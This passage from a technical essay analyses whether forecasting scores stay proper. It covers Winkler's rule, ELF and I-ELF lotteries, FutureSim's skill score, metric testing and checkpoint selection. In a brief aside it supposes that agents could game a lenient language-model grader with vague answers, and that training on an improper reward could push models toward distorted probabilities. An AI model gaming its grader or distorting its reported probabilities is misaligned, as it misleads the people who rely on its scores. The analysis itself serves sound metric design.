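The divisor depends on the forecaster's own report, which normally breaks the rule for subtracted baselines. It does no harm here because it doesn't depend on the outcome and changes only at the baseline, where the gain is zero. Before division, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has an expected gain of (q − b)² − (p − q)². If q is above b, any report below b is further from q than b is, so its expected gain is negative and stays negative when divided by a positive number. The divisor is constant for reports above b, so q is the best report among them, and its expected gain is positive. The same argument works when q is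 below b. If q equals b, every other report has a negative expected gain.

An honest forecaster's expected score is (q − b)²/T. This is a strictly convex function of q, so Gneiting and Raftery's method for building proper scores also produces this rule. The expected score is lowest when q equals the baseline b, whereas the symmetric rules that Winkler wanted to replace give a well-calibrated forecaster the worst expected score at a probability of one half, even for rain in a desert.

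The table shows the running example, with a baseline of 0.1.

| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.395 | −0.099 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | −0.296 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.222 | −0.556 |

The rule weights questions unevenly. It divides gains by 0.01 for reports below the baseline and by 0.81 for reports above it, so an honest belief of 0.05 scores as much on average (0.25) as an honest belief of 0.55. Someone who reports 0 and is wrong loses 19 points, and would lose 199 with a baseline of 0.01. A few such misses can dominate an average. If a model can't get every probability right, training it on this rule would make it concentrate on the questions where the chance of rain is below normal.

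The baseline must not contain information about the outcome that the forecaster lacks. If b were a market price from after the forecast, T would be correlated with the outcome, and the tilt would return.

### The rule on US rain forecasts

Winkler applied the rule to rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service made for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) reports that the correlation with the cities' average climatology was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score. A score that closely follows the local climate reflects where a forecaster works more than how skillful they are. The lower correlation for Winkler's score is therefore encouraging, but it isn't proof, because forecasters in wetter cities may really have been more or less skillful.

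Lai and co-authors repeated the comparison for six cities from 2005 to 2009. The skill score rose steeply with the frequency of rain (slope 0.95), while Winkler's score rose much less (slope 0.12). Six cities is a small sample, and the confidence intervals were much wider for the driest ones.

The formula they print is also flawed, because its divisor changes with the report. The divisor is the gain that the forecaster's actual report would earn if the outcome fell on its side of the baseline. Any report above the baseline, however slightly, therefore scores exactly 1 if it rains. With a baseline of 0.1, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 can expect a score of 0.218 from reporting 0.11, but only 0.125 from reporting honestly. The best strategy is to report as close to the baseline as possible, on the same side of it as the belief. Lai and colleagues nevertheless call the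 score proper. If they computed it as printed, their six-city result is about a different score from Winkler's.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the same divisor and also calls the score strictly proper. It uses a log-score version to compare forecasts of 25,165 baseball games and finds that no other forecaster beat the betting odds. That conclusion is safe because plain differences in Brier score also led to it.

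Winkler's rule is for yes-or-no events. For other forecasts, *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) proposes a way to standardize proper scores that keeps them proper. One version divides the error by the average error the forecast implies, then adds the logarithm of that implied error. The logarithm removes the advantage that division alone would give to vague forecasts, which imply large errors.

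### Lotteries for a single prize

A contest with one prize can't be strictly incentive compatible if it picks the winner by a deterministic rule. Witkowski and colleagues therefore let better scores buy a better chance of winning. In their lottery, called ELF, the first of two forecasters wins with probability

½ + ½(B₂ − B₁),

where B₁ and B₂ are the two Brier scores. The forecaster's own score has a constant multiplier and the rest depends only on the rival and the outcome, so the honest report gives the best chance. The two chances always add up to one, which was the purpose of dividing by the sum of the scores. With n forecasters, each starts with a chance of 1/n and gains or loses 1/n times the difference between the others' average Brier score and their own. The score has to be bounded, or some chances would be negative, so ELF can't use the log score.

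The drawback is that luck decides most of the result. In the running example, a forecaster who reports 0.3 against a rival who reports 0.1 wins 66 percent of the time if it rains and 46 percent if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, their overall chance of winning is 52 percent by that belief. Witkowski and co-authors prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other honest lottery can pick the more accurate forecaster more often if it treats the two alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favors the more accurate one.

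Adding events doesn't help if the organizer averages each forecaster's chances of winning across events. With n forecasters, the best one then wins with a probability of at most 2/n, which is 2 percent in a field of 100. I-ELF avoids this limit by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reports remain optimal as long as the forecasters consider the events unrelated, and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches one as the number of events grows.

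The better forecaster's chance of winning the I-ELF prize approaches one slowly. It is about 66 percent over 100 days like the one in the running example, and takes about 1,700 days to reach 95 percent. If the same forecaster reports honestly, it has a 98 percent chance of a better total score than the baseline after 100 days.

This gets worse as the number of forecasters grows. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) calculated how many events are enough to select a nearly optimal forecaster. The table uses their formulas to give the number of events that is enough, with 100 forecasters, for a 95 percent chance of choosing one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

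| Way of choosing the winner | Events that are enough |
|---|---|
| I-ELF, by the original proof | 17.6 million |
| I-ELF, by Frongillo and colleagues' sharper proof | 444,000 |
| Highest total score, if everyone reports honestly | 1,520 |

These are guarantees for the worst case, so fewer events will often be enough. But the number I-ELF needs in the worst case does grow roughly in proportion to n log n. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always wrong. The perfect forecaster has a 2 percent chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1 percent chance. Over a few hundred events, one of the 99 can easily win more lotteries than the perfect forecaster by luck.

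Frongillo and co-authors also found a compromise, in which the organizer chooses the winner at random, with probabilities that change only gradually as total scores change. Any report far from a forecaster's belief is then worse for that forecaster than some other report, whatever the rivals do. Forecasters may still shade their reports slightly, but the number of events needed grows only with log n, as it does when the highest total score wins. Many contests still have too few events. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants, and a knockout tournament of 68 teams has only 67 games.

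### A baseline whose error never changes

A percent improvement is harmless if the baseline has the same error whatever happens. *FutureSim*, a benchmark from May 2026, achieves this with an unusual baseline, which is to make no forecast at all. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, give AI agents dated news articles day by day and ask them about events from January to March 2026. The questions have no list of choices. An agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability, and the probabilities may add up to less than one. The score is

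1 − Σ (p(o) − 1[o = y])²,

where y is the correct answer, 1[o = y] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other, and the sum runs over the named answers and y. An answer that the agent did not name has p = 0. A confident correct forecast scores 1, and putting all the probability on one wrong answer scores −1. An agent that names nothing always scores 0.

Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55 percent chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25 percent and the 49ers 10 percent, and the Seahawks win. The squared errors are 0.2025, 0.0625 and 0.01, so the score, which is one minus their sum, is 0.725.

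The proof that the score is strictly proper is short. If a named answer o turns out to be correct, the score works out to 2p(o) − Σp². If none does, it is −Σp². An agent with beliefs π(o) therefore expects

2Σπ(o)p(o) − Σp(o)² = Σπ(o)² − Σ(p(o) − π(o))².

Only the last sum depends on the reported probabilities, and it is zero only when the report is honest. An honest agent's expected score is Σπ², which increases with each answer of positive probability the agent adds. An agent limited to five answers should therefore name the five it thinks most likely.

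Goel and co-authors call this a Brier skill score, and it has the form of one minus a ratio. The error of the empty forecast is (0 − 1)² = 1 on every question, so dividing by it changes nothing. Murphy's skill score differs only in its baseline. It uses climatology, whose error depends on the weather, which is why the score is not strictly proper.

Under this formula, a well-calibrated agent with little knowledge has an expected score near zero but never below it. Apart from bad luck or grading errors, a negative average therefore means that the agent's probabilities are wrong, usually because it is overconfident. Several open-weight models had negative averages with their standard software. GPT-5.5 did best, but in 27 percent of the cases where its top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least one half.

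The proof assumes that the grader correctly identifies whether two answers mean the same thing. *FutureSim* uses another language model as the grader. If that model accepted vague answers, agents could score well by giving answers that cover many outcomes.

### How to test a proposed metric

One can test a metric by writing it as a multiplier times a proper score, plus a remainder, and listing what each part depends on. The rule for subtracted baselines then settles most cases. A metric that can't be written this way, because it counts wins, clips losses or takes a root, needs separate analysis. A metric that fails this check may still be proper, as Winkler's rule shows.

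The next check can be done in a spreadsheet. For each belief from 0.01 to 0.99 and several baselines, it computes the expected metric of every possible report and finds the report that scores highest. The table shows a few results. Where the metric has no exact optimum, reports are limited to steps of 0.01.

| Metric | Belief 0.05, baseline 0.1 | Belief 0.3, baseline 0.1 | Belief 0.6, baseline 0.1 | Belief 0.3, baseline 0.5 |
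|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in Brier score | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Winkler's rule | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Winkler's rule with the misprinted divisor | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Percent improvement on each question | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.3 |
| Win against the baseline | any below 0.1 | any below 0.1 | any above 0.1 | any below 0.5 |

In the last column, percent improvement passes at a baseline of 0.5, so the test should use more than one baseline. The bottom row shows that ties matter too, because a metric that scores 0.01 and 0.09 equally gives no reason to be accurate. The test should also record how much the highest-scoring report gains over the honest one, since a tiny gain may not matter in practice.

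Some metrics need a simulation at this stage. For a score that pools many questions, the program has to draw outcomes for the other questions, including rare and correlated outcomes. For a contest, it has to include rivals whose reports are related to the outcome. The program should also cover ordered categories, where even a uniform baseline can move the optimal report away from the honest one.

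The final check is to train a small model on data whose true probabilities are known. Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test is a good template. If the reward is percent improvement over a baseline of 0.1, their model's reported probability for a category with a true rate of 0.3 should drift to 0.01, the lowest it can report. This check can also catch faults that the spreadsheet misses because the training method causes them, as standard GRPO does.

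The developer should do a second run with the raw proper score and the simplest possible training method, to tell a bad metric from a bad optimizer. The true rates should include some near 0 and 1, and the developer should compare the model's reports with them instead of relying on accuracy. Training should continue past the best validation score, since a slow drift toward 0 or 1 may only show up later. Failing the test is a strong reason not to use the metric, although passing it doesn't guarantee good behavior in a large model.

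### The conversions compared

The verdicts in this table concern the incentive to report honestly or, for benchmark scores, to produce the behavior with the best raw score.

| Conversion | Keeps the incentive? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a baseline's score | Yes | The report must not affect the baseline's score |
| Percent improvement on each question | No | Harmless if the baseline's error is the same for every outcome |
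| Skill score over a whole test set | Nearly | The baseline's total error must be predictable, so rare or correlated events are a problem |
| Skill score with a divisor fixed in advance | Yes | The divisor must not use the test outcomes |
| Winkler's rule | Yes | The divisor may use only the baseline and the side of it the report is on |
| *FutureSim*'s skill score | Yes | The grader must match answers correctly |
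| Square root of an average Brier score | No | The distortion is negligible over hundreds of questions |
| Counting losses as zero | No | Less harmful for a long total than for each question |
| Dividing by the sum or average of all forecasters' scores or bets | No | None |
| Equitable score for probabilities | At best weakly | It can be proper but never strictly proper; Taggart and Loveday's simplest rule rewards only being on the right side of climatology |
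| Win rate on single questions | No | More questions do not help |
| Prize for the best total | No | Nearly honest between two evenly matched, uncertain rivals |
| ELF | Yes | The score must be bounded |
| I-ELF | Yes | Forecasters must also consider the events unrelated |
| Linear rescaling of a benchmark score | Yes, within a task | It changes how much each task counts |
| Mean win rate across models | Not in general | The order of two models can depend on a third |
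| Subtracting a group's mean reward | Yes | Answers must not affect one another's rewards |
| Dividing by a group's standard deviation | No, for uncertain outcomes | With fixed right-or-wrong rewards, it changes only the weight of each prompt |

### Training on the raw score and reporting the relative one

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training on a raw proper score and computing the relative number afterwards, as *AlphaBet* does with its comparison to the crowd. The divisor is then not part of the training objective, so training can't push the model to exploit it.

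But people still see the reported number and use it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose training on the Brier score has produced three checkpoints that report 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on days like the one in the running example.

| Checkpoint reports | Expected Brier score | Expected improvement, dividing on each question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | −548% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | −204% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0% |

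Although the training was sound, a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best percent improvement will release the one that has learned nothing beyond climatology and discard those that learned more.

A metric that is unsafe for training can still be safe for choosing among candidates. When all the candidates answer the same questions, a skill score computed over the whole test set leaves their ranking unchanged, as does a square root taken after averaging. Percent improvement on each question, win rates and clipped scores can change the ranking.

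Two strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two candidates is better. In an example from Witkowski and co-authors, the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score favors the second forecaster, while the spherical score favors the first. Both scores rank a report of 0.7 above either forecast, but they disagree about which error is worse. A developer should therefore choose the selection score based on which errors matter in use.

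Selection can do more harm when there are more candidates and they differ more. Choosing among three checkpoints that report between 0.29 and 0.31 can do little damage, but a search over hundreds of prompts, tools and settings can do much more. Goel and colleagues chose the features of their own agent software by testing them on earlier questions, and the resulting software raised several open-weight models from negative to positive skill. They suggest *FutureSim* as a test for agents that improve their own software. An agent that repeatedly changes its software and keeps whatever scores best is in effect training on the reported metric. *FutureSim*'s score is strictly proper, so it gives no incentive to distort probabilities, whereas a win rate would.

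A developer can select checkpoints and settings on the raw score, but cannot control which published systems other people adopt. Users and buyers pick from leaderboards, and other developers copy the methods of the top-ranked developers. Apparently no published experiment has measured how far this selection moves forecasts away from honest probabilities. Leaderboard operators could reduce the risk with little effort by ranking systems on a raw proper score over a common set of questions and showing the relative score beside it.
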